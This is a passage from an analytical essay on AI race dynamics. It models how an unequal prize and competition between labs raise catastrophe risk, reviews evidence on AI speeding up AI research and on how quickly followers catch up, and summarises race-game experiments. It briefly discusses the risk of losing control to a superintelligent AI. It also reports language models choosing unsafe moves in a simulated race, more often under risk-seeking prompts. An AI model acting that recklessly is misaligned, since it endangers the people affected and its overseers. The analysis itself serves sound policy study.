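A research share of 0.06 per cent nearly halts research at first, but the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months the stock is about 2,900 times as large, and 0.06 per cent of it is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. Investors would have to fund that growth for almost six years while new capabilities arrived slowly. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent and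 the risk would be 47 per cent.

### Why the order of removal matters

The risk under racing is 69 percentage points higher than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of this gap, or 91 per cent. If labs instead begin by counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

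The two answers differ because the two forces' effects multiply. On its own, ignoring the danger to rivals triples the stopping point, from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent, while the contest raises it elevenfold, to 2.75 per cent. Together they raise it 33-fold, so removing either one also removes much of the other's effect.

When Gan assumes a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if he removes the contest first, 20 per cent if he removes it second, and 44 per cent on average. With less danger, *V* is only 1.7 per cent at the same speed, so a weaker contest can explain why labs go that fast. The contest then raises the stopping point about 2.3-fold, less than the hazard externality does.

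This comparison changes the contest as well as the danger, because to keep the labs at the same speed Gan has to cut the contest sensitivity to about 0.01. At that level, a lab a year ahead of a single rival has only a 53 per cent chance of winning. Someone who thinks a year's lead would matter more than that could leave the sensitivity at 0.075. By Gan's formulas, labs facing a 25 per cent risk would then race with every chip not reserved for safety, even if they counted all the danger they added. The contest's average share of the gap would be nearly 90 per cent. The 44 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming that labs would race no faster if the danger were lower.

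### How far sharing the prize could go

In this model, sharing the prize means moving money from the part that only the winner gets to the part that every lab keeps. The table holds the industry's value at 600 and the sensitivity at 0.075. Gan reports the risks for prize shares of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the other two rows follow from his formula.

| Prize's share of industry value | Payoff to winner / each loser | Chips used for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
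|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 500 / 50 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 0.5 | 400 / 100 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.25 | 300 / 150 | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.13 | 253 / 173 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 0 | 200 / 200 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

Halving the prize's share from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, and cutting it to zero lowers the risk by another 37. A partial agreement is therefore worth having, though more than half of the benefit comes from the second cut, which makes the payoffs equal. With equal payoffs the risk is still 12 per cent, twice the risk under the common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger to the others.

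Removing one of the three labs would do nearly as much as halving the prize's share. Two labs with the same businesses and the same prize use 11 per cent of their chips for research, and the risk is 53 per cent. With four labs, all race at full speed and the risk is 81 per cent. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs.

### Sharing findings instead of money

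Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately and all labs build on the same knowledge. No lab can then get ahead, so each has an equal chance of winning no matter what it does. The winner still keeps the whole prize of 300, so publication can end the contest for speed without narrowing the prize gap.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When one of three labs does extra research, it brings the shared arrival date forward by a third as much as all three would together and adds a third as much danger, so it faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, with a risk of 6 per cent, whereas dividing the money equally would leave the risk at 12 per cent.

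Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that delays publication keeps a head start until it publishes, and a lab that keeps some research private again has a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read the findings, a possibility Gan's model leaves out. The model also doesn't count revenue from customers towards the labs' payoffs, so the labs give up nothing they value by doing research. If revenue did count, each lab might prefer to serve customers and let the others do the research, as firms do in patent races when the loser's payoff is too high.

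### What the figures rest on

Most of the inputs are judgements. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also takes his 40 per cent risk for a year's pause from the AI Futures Project, which gave that figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. He assumed the discount rate, the prize's share of industry value, the growth in computing power, and an even split of the danger between training models and using them. He fitted the contest sensitivity to an assumed racing speed, with half of all chips used for research, so the contest's share of the 8.3 per cent is whatever impatience and the hazard externality don't explain, which is 7.5.

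But labs might also go fast because they think the danger is far below 75 per cent. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent, impatience and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though these estimates aren't for a full-speed takeoff. If lab leaders hold similar views, their speed is weak evidence that the prize is driving them.

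The calibration also fails if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. With a nine-month takeoff, each month is so dangerous that a lab whose rivals use half their chips for research does better by nearly stopping or by going flat out. If the sensitivity stays at 0.075, all three labs go flat out and the risk is 77 per cent. With a 36-month takeoff, they use 33 per cent of their chips for research and the risk is 66 per cent. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in both cases, so that result depends less on the length of the takeoff than on the level of danger.

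The model's results depend on safety research making progress. If labs learned nothing from it, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous AI models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. If it progressed at three quarters of the assumed rate, racing labs would go at full speed and the risk would be 89 per cent. Gan's labs also cannot change speed when they see a rival pull ahead or slow down, so the model cannot represent the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

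### When the danger drops out of the decision

In Gan's model, a lab takes into account a third of the danger it adds. In David Tan's model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state deciding whether to deploy AGI first takes none of it into account. The loss would be the same if its rival deployed first, so it cancels out when the state compares the two outcomes. Let *q* be the probability that the AGI is safe and *V* now be its value. *I* is again the cost of deployment, and *D* each state's loss in a catastrophe. In a winner-take-all race, the state that deploys first can expect *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − *q*)*D*.

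With *q* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, as in the previous section, a state wants to go first once *V* passes 1.25, but it can expect to gain from deployment only if *V* is above 3.75. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At *V* = 3, for example, a state that deploys expects to lose 0.6, and it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 2 if its rival went first. If *D* is 100, the region stretches from 1.25 to 26.25, because a worse catastrophe raises the *V* at which a state can expect to gain from deployment but not the *V* at which it wants to go first.

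Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, a state that waits still faces the same danger from its rival.

The cancellation therefore depends on the rival deploying at once, with an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that the rival would wait another year, by which time safety research had raised *q* to 0.9. At *V* = 3 and *D* = 10, the expected loss is still 0.6 from going first and 1 from waiting, so the state deploys. At *D* = 100, the expected loss is 18.6 from going first and 10 from waiting, so the state waits. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the decision again once waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. Tan says his model describes a race already under way, in which a state takes its rival's acceleration for granted,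 while RAND's model describes the choice before the race starts. Tan's assumption seems fair for the last days before deployment, but less so for the months or years of development that Gan models.

Shared danger can also speed up the race. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, going first cuts its expected loss by a tenth of *D*. Tan calls this the saviour premium and points to Amodei, Altman and Musk as lab leaders who have justified racing this way. With *D* = 10 the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would go first for any prize, even if the prize were shared equally. Sharing works on a lab that wants to win, but one that fears its rival's carelessness needs some assurance about the rival's safety.

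Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for 2*D*, enough to cover both states' losses. He concedes that nobody could post such a sum in advance if *D* were a global catastrophe. The deposit might be smaller than he calculates, though. In his formula, a state loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, but in his description it forfeits the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. In the example with *D* = 10, a deposit of 4 forfeited for certain would deter as much as a deposit of 20 forfeited with a probability of 20 per cent.

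### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, a single lab can reduce the risk only a little by slowing down. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of that fall comes from the lab's own restraint, since the risk would drop to 61 per cent even if its rivals didn't respond. By Gan's curve, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 per cent. If it cut its research share to 10 per cent instead, its rivals would cut theirs only to 46 per cent and the risk would still be 68 per cent.

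A voluntary promise by every lab would have the same weakness, because each would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not include even such a promise. Despite its title, the accord concerns AI in general, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The commitments carry no penalties, but Trump called them "morally binding", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

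The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) supports Gan's view that the accord doesn't limit speed. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work and fix any problems, an outside auditor must assess them independently, and a board committee must oversee the results. Fixing problems could delay a lab, but the quoted text doesn't require a company to stop training while it does so. The statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" also omits the danger that one company's speed creates for the rest.

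The audits could still make AI safer. In Gan's model, if they led every lab to raise the share of its chips used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs kept to their old speed, but they respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining chips into research. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would cut the risk to 4 per cent. If the audits instead made safety research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent once the labs sped up in response.

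The accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may not learn enough from them to trust one another. Its text suggests that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. This would make the checks compulsory but wouldn't limit how fast each lab could go.

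## Whether the first to AGI would take everything

Gan had to assume how much of the AI industry's value goes to the winner, and how strongly a lead affects who wins (the contest sensitivity). Both depend on what happens once one lab gets ahead. The prize is steep if a modest lead brings that lab nearly everything. Rivals have usually matched the best public models within months, which suggests a shallow prize, where the labs behind still do well. But AI now speeds up AI research, so a lead of a few months may soon matter more.

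### How a lead could grow

The strongest argument for a steep prize, where the winner gets far more than the runner-up, is that a small lead may grow. A lab that uses its strongest model to help build the next one makes faster progress, and the next model speeds up the work further. A rival a few months behind has a weaker model to help it, so it may fall further back.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI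 and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, or that the benchmarks suit some labs' models better than others'.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for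 experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up this much. If so, a rival without a comparable model could not catch up by hiring either. But the same square root limits how quickly the leader pulls away. Suppose the leader's model multiplies its researchers' labour by ten and a follower's older model multiplies it by five. With equal numbers of chips, the leader's research goes 3.2 times as fast as it would without AI and the follower's 2.2 times, so the follower moves at 70 per cent of the leader's pace.

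A lead of a given number of months also matters more when everyone speeds up. If two labs are three months apart and both progress at twice the old pace, their models differ as much as models six months apart used to. At ten times the old pace, they would differ as much as models two and a half years apart used to.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much greater acceleration soon. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human team without AI. The forecast doesn't cover how far apart the labs will be. If three labs automate research within a few months of each other, each month will matter more, but there may not be a single leader.

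### Keeping the best models in-house

Labs may also protect a lead by not selling their best models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, describe an argument over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

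If the leader keeps its model internal, rivals can't rent it or train their own models on its answers. The leader would give up some revenue, but it could still sell products or discoveries that the model helped create. The employees are mainly concerned about safety, but a policy adopted for safety could still increase the advantage of being first. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

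Secrecy also makes a growing lead harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help its rivals go faster. The redactions are evidence that Anthropic has an advantage, but also that it could easily lose it, since a lab whose rivals had no hope of catching up would have less reason to hide its methods.

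### How quickly followers catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the best public record of how long a lead lasts. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each major open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

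This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model in the comparison, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, so customers could buy a match for Claude Fable 5.1 after about 52 days.

Other tests show a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open model in that comparison scored 160, between the scores of two OpenAI models released in March and April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

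*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide. On public scores, the lag has fallen, though not steadily, since late 2024, when it was close to ten months by yaroslavvb's calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026.

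The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. A Google model released in early September had scored only 157. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a new record of 174. These labs are the most likely to compete for the prize, so their near-ties are stronger evidence of a close race than the lag of the open models.

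The lag can also show whether followers are speeding up. If the leader doubled its pace while a follower three months behind kept to the old one, the follower would be seven and a half months behind after a year. Raschka's figures show no such growth in the lag. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in summer 2026, was 95 days behind at release, and its successor was 64 days behind. So the followers seem to be accelerating too, at least relative to public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

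### Customers, prices and adoption

Customers have not stayed with whoever was first. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At 3.5-fold and tenfold annual growth, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival that started with five times its revenue in about 18 months.

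Competition also limits what a leader can charge. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model produces, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On one widely used index, the two models scored 55 and 58. Todd thinks fierce competition from open models makes AI more likely to be priced below its value than above it, in which case much of the benefit goes to customers instead of the winner.

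But many customers still pay for the best model. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. It counts only four substantial providers of closed models, compared with a crowded market for open ones.

The value of a lead depends on whether the leader can renew it. Suppose having the best model earns a lab an extra $1 billion a month, and the lab discounts future profit by 1 per cent a month. A lead that lasts three months and then ends is worth about $3 billion. A lab that always stays three months ahead earns the extra $1 billion every month, so its lead is worth $100 billion, the same as if rivals never caught up with any of its models. Rapid catch-up therefore makes the prize small only if the lead also passes from lab to lab. It has done so recently, but a lab that automated its research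 first might be able to stay ahead.

Slow adoption gives followers more time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, notes the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they affect the economy. If businesses take two years to adopt a new kind of AI, a rival that arrives three months later has missed only an eighth of that period. This delay protects the rival's market share, but it would do little to slow a lab that uses the AI for its own research, because that lab doesn't have to wait for customers.

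### What would preserve or erode a lead

Chips are probably the most durable advantage, because a rival can't copy them as it can an idea. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In Cotra's simple model, a country with seven times as many chips for experiments and the same research labour would make algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. This advantage belongs to the United States as a whole, so it doesn't help one American lab beat another unless that lab gets most of the chips.

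A lab with more customers can spread the cost of training over more sales, learn from how more people use its products, and spend the extra revenue on chips. These advantages could let a leader get further ahead even without automated research. But Anthropic's faster growth suggests that a smaller rival can still overcome them.

Copying is the most disputed way of catching up. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Critics of Chinese labs say their progress depends on it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disagrees. American labs strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, and Chinese labs then released no flagship model for about two months. But Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the defences, and the company attributes the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 to original changes in the model's design.

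This shows that the defences did not stop progress, but it does not show how much Moonshot had learned from American models before the defences were in place. When Kimi K3 came out in July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. Its successor did narrow the gap, but more than three months later an American model was still ahead. In any case, distillation would be harder if labs stopped selling access to their strongest models.

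The effect of a leak on a developer's lead depends on what the lead is based on. A researcher who changes employers takes ideas, but not chips or the trained model. A thief who copies the model's weights gets all its current abilities, but may not have enough chips to run many copies or train a successor. A leak could therefore end a lead based on a secret method in a day, but a lead based on chips would survive.

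Governments can also limit how much of the prize a lab keeps. Regulators could make it share its technology or forbid it to use a model, and Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows about its own acceleration. A state could also seize the leading lab. The company's owners would then lose much of the prize, but the state might keep its whole lead over other countries, so finishing first rather than second could matter more to governments than to investors.

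### Military advantage and the three barriers

If the first superintelligence gave its owner military dominance, market shares would hardly matter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what a state would need to gain such a decisive advantage. Its military power would have to improve very suddenly, or rivals could build similar systems and keep up. Superintelligence would also have to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman think AGI is less likely than superintelligence to meet these conditions, because a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through the economy rather than by developing it first.

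Experts disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

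Katzke and Futerman do not try to settle whether a decisive advantage is possible. They argue that if it is, a state that sets out to win the race faces three barriers:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. This danger is small only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or believes it can still win.
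- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage is also where the risk of losing control is highest in theory.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the AI would have unprecedented power at home, probably too much for a democracy to survive.

Suppose a state has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war, then a 70 per cent chance of keeping control, then a 60 per cent chance of remaining a democracy. These numbers are invented, but together they give it a 34 per cent chance of doing all three. If it has only an even chance of being first, its chance of getting what it wanted falls to 17 per cent.

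The point about war counts against Aschenbrenner's argument that a clear lead is safer than a close race. A rival's hope of winning the race is one of its reasons not to attack, and a clear lead takes that hope away.

The barriers make winning less attractive, but a state that stays out of the race could still suffer from a war or from a rival's loss of control over its AI. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The third barrier, concentration of power, may not deter everyone. Citizens would lose from it, but a leader who expected to hold that power might consider it part of the prize.

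They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems less likely now than it did in 2024, since models closely related to the ones Anthropic sells are helping to speed up its research.

### The prize that racers believe in

Labs and states act on what they believe about the prize, even if they are wrong. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Policy has not always matched this rhetoric. Katzke and Futerman wrote at the end of 2024 that the idea had not yet had much effect on American military and industrial policy, and Rendall and his co-authors found in 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

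A mistaken belief can be dangerous even if it is only partly held. In Armstrong and colleagues' case without information, with two labs and µ = 1, both labs would take full precautions if they knew the prize would be split 60/40. If that is the true split but both labs think there is a 30 per cent chance that the winner will take everything, they expect an average division of 72/28. Their safety level then falls to 0.82, and the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 18 per cent.

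Believing that the first to AGI would take everything can also make it true. A lab that expects a small lead to be decisive has more reason to keep its best models in-house and hide its methods, which makes it harder for others to catch up. States might do the same by treating AI research as a military secret. Even an unfounded fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage could make a state quicker to attack in a crisis.

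We can estimate how much labs think winning is worth from what they are willing to spend. Mark Zuckerberg, as quoted earlier, thought it riskier for Meta to be late than to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars. Suppose spending $200 billion raises a lab's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and brings no other benefit. The spending then makes sense only if winning is worth at least $2 trillion more than losing.

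But data centres also serve today's customers. If the lab earns back three quarters of the money from those customers, the better odds cost it $50 billion, and winning needs to be worth only $500 billion more than losing. Spending that grows in line with sales is therefore weak evidence that a lab believes in a huge prize. Commitments that it can't cancel, and that far exceed any revenue it expects from products like today's, are stronger evidence. Even these don't show that the lab expects the winner to take everything, because it may think that the market will be large enough for several companies and that it has to spend heavily to be one of them.

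### What would distinguish a steep prize from a shallow one

Some observations would provide more direct evidence than spending or public statements.

| Observation | If the prize is steep | If the prize is shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between the labs' best internal models | Grows as AI does more of the research | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Speed-up from AI at labs behind the leader | Much smaller than at the leader | About the same as at the leader |
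| Lab with the best model | Stays the same for several generations | Changes every few months |
| The leader's profit margin after rivals improve | Holds up or rises | Falls within months |
| Progress of a rival that gets the leader's methods | Still falls behind, for lack of chips | Catches up |
| Military tests of AI against hidden nuclear forces | AI finds them reliably | Countermeasures keep working |

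The internal lag would probably be the most informative, because a growing lead would appear there before it appeared in prices or military power. Public benchmarks will become less useful for this if labs stop releasing their best models. Evaluators could test several labs' internal models on the same private questions and publish only the differences. So far METR has published this kind of assessment for Anthropic, but we can't tell from one lab's acceleration whether the others are keeping up. The labs would have to agree to the comparison, and those that most expect a small lead to be decisive have the most reason to refuse.

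## What people and firms have done when prizes were unequal

A very unequal prize is dangerous only if labs respond to it as they do in the models. Researchers can't run experiments on AI labs, so the closest evidence comes from paid volunteers in a race game, software developers in a contest, and biologists competing to publish. Only some of this evidence is about how the prize is divided, and very little is about companies.

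### A race game with small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of Han and colleagues' race online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company that competed against one other. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. An unsafe move covered one and a half steps instead of one and earned more, with the same speeds and payoffs per round as in the original model. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the leader won 100 points, worth £2, or the players split them equally if they were tied.

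As in the original, a player's risk of losing everything to a setback grew with the share of their moves that were unsafe, but here only a winner or tied winner could suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. After each round, the players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that 56 per cent of moves after the first round were unsafe, both when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90. Before collecting any data, they had predicted that people would play safe more often at the higher risk. They had also predicted that attitudes to risk would affect how often people chose unsafe moves, but the gamble each participant chose from a set of six before the race did not predict how they played.

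In the 10 per cent group, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe, significantly more than in the other two groups in a simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 per cent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

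These results match the theory poorly. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, the evolutionary model predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe moves at the three levels of risk when success strongly drives imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han got closer to the real figures by making imitation very weak. In that version, a player who sees another earning 10 points more copies them only 52 per cent of the time, so the better fit depends on players copying each other almost at random.

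Even at the highest maximum risk, 90 per cent, players have a good reason to make some unsafe moves. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The chance of a setback is only about 12 per cent, and the player can expect about 97 points. If both always play unsafe, they can expect only 7 points each.

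Every group competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment doesn't test whether sharing the prize would make people more careful. A second version could test this by giving the leader 60 points and the other player 40. The expected total with the single unsafe move would then be 62 points instead of 97, barely more than the 59 from staying safe.

### How players responded to each other

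After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that the odds of a player playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who played unsafe in the first round also tended to do so more often later.

There is weaker evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to play unsafe, the effect emphasized in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first moves. Players who had just made an unsafe move did not show the same tendency. Averaged across all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play unsafe, perhaps because unsafe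 moves had put them ahead.

The link with the rival's last move is also less certain than it first appears. It is less than half as strong, and just misses statistical significance, in a second analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

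If people do copy each other, restraint could spread as well as recklessness, which would support the case for letting labs see what their rivals are doing. But the players learned of every move immediately and could be sure the information was accurate, whereas a lab may learn months later that a rival has changed speed.

The private risk is a bigger difference from the race to AGI. In the game, a player who fell behind could no longer suffer a setback and kept the points from each round. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, staying half a step behind a reckless rival was safer than drawing level. A lab that falls behind a reckless rival could still be harmed by a catastrophe that the rival causes. People might take more care if their own haste could ruin someone else, or less if they expected the rival to ruin them anyway, and we cannot tell which from this experiment. The stakes were also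 tiny, since the prize was no larger than the fee for taking part.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People played unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

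GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not play like a person. When the paper measured how much each feature of the game helped to predict a player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more, using all 11 of the common opening sequences that the paper identified, whereas Claude Opus 5 used only two.

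Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round at a maximum risk of 10 per cent and almost never at 90 per cent. These are the best choices for two players who always act alike. Always playing unsafe gives each of them an expected 61 points at 10 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent, while always playing safe gives 59 at both. But Claude faced a copy of itself, so its safe play at 90 per cent is weak evidence of how it would treat a different rival.

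Changing the instructions given to AI models had a much larger effect than people's attitudes to risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A lab that let AI agents make some of its development decisions could therefore get very different behaviour from the same model by changing the wording of its instructions, even if the prize stayed the same.

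The paper also reports races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe moves was 16, 27 and 22 per cent respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Neither share rose steadily with the number of rivals, although the theory of larger races might suggest it would. But adding players also changed the payoffs in each round, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of players.

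It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. A language model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of who is winning.

### Risk-taking in tournaments

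Tournament experiments provide more direct evidence about the prize gap. In their review of these experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when the contest is closer to winner-take-all. They add that the results vary with the contest's rules, the players' standing and their earlier wins and losses. The greater risk-taking broadly matches what the models predict, though participants in these experiments risked only their own winnings.

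*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied a contest in which two people each chose a safe or a risky strategy. In theory, their choices should depend on how far ahead one of them is and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. The participants mostly did as predicted.

A made-up example shows why both factors matter. Suppose the leader is one point ahead. The safe strategy adds nothing to a player's score, and the risky one adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. If both play safe, the leader always wins. If only the follower gambles, the follower wins 31 per cent of the time, or 16 per cent if the lead is two points.

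The leader can respond by gambling too. If the two gambles are unrelated, this raises the follower's chance of winning from 31 to 36 per cent. If they always succeed or fail together, it guarantees the leader's victory. In this example, the leader should copy the gamble once the correlation between the two is above one half. Two labs that try the same new training method might be in this position, because if the method works for one, it will probably work for the other. The leader can then protect its lead by taking the same risk, so a large lead would not necessarily make it cautious, although it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

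Risk-taking also seems to depend on the number of rivals and what players can see of them. In laboratory tournaments played over many rounds, people took significantly less risk when they faced fewer opponents, or when they could no longer see what the winner of each round had chosen. The first result fits the case for fewer racers. The second suggests that openness can encourage risk, because people who see only that a gamble paid off may learn to gamble. So it probably matters whether labs see each other's precautions or only each other's successes.

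### One large prize or ten smaller ones

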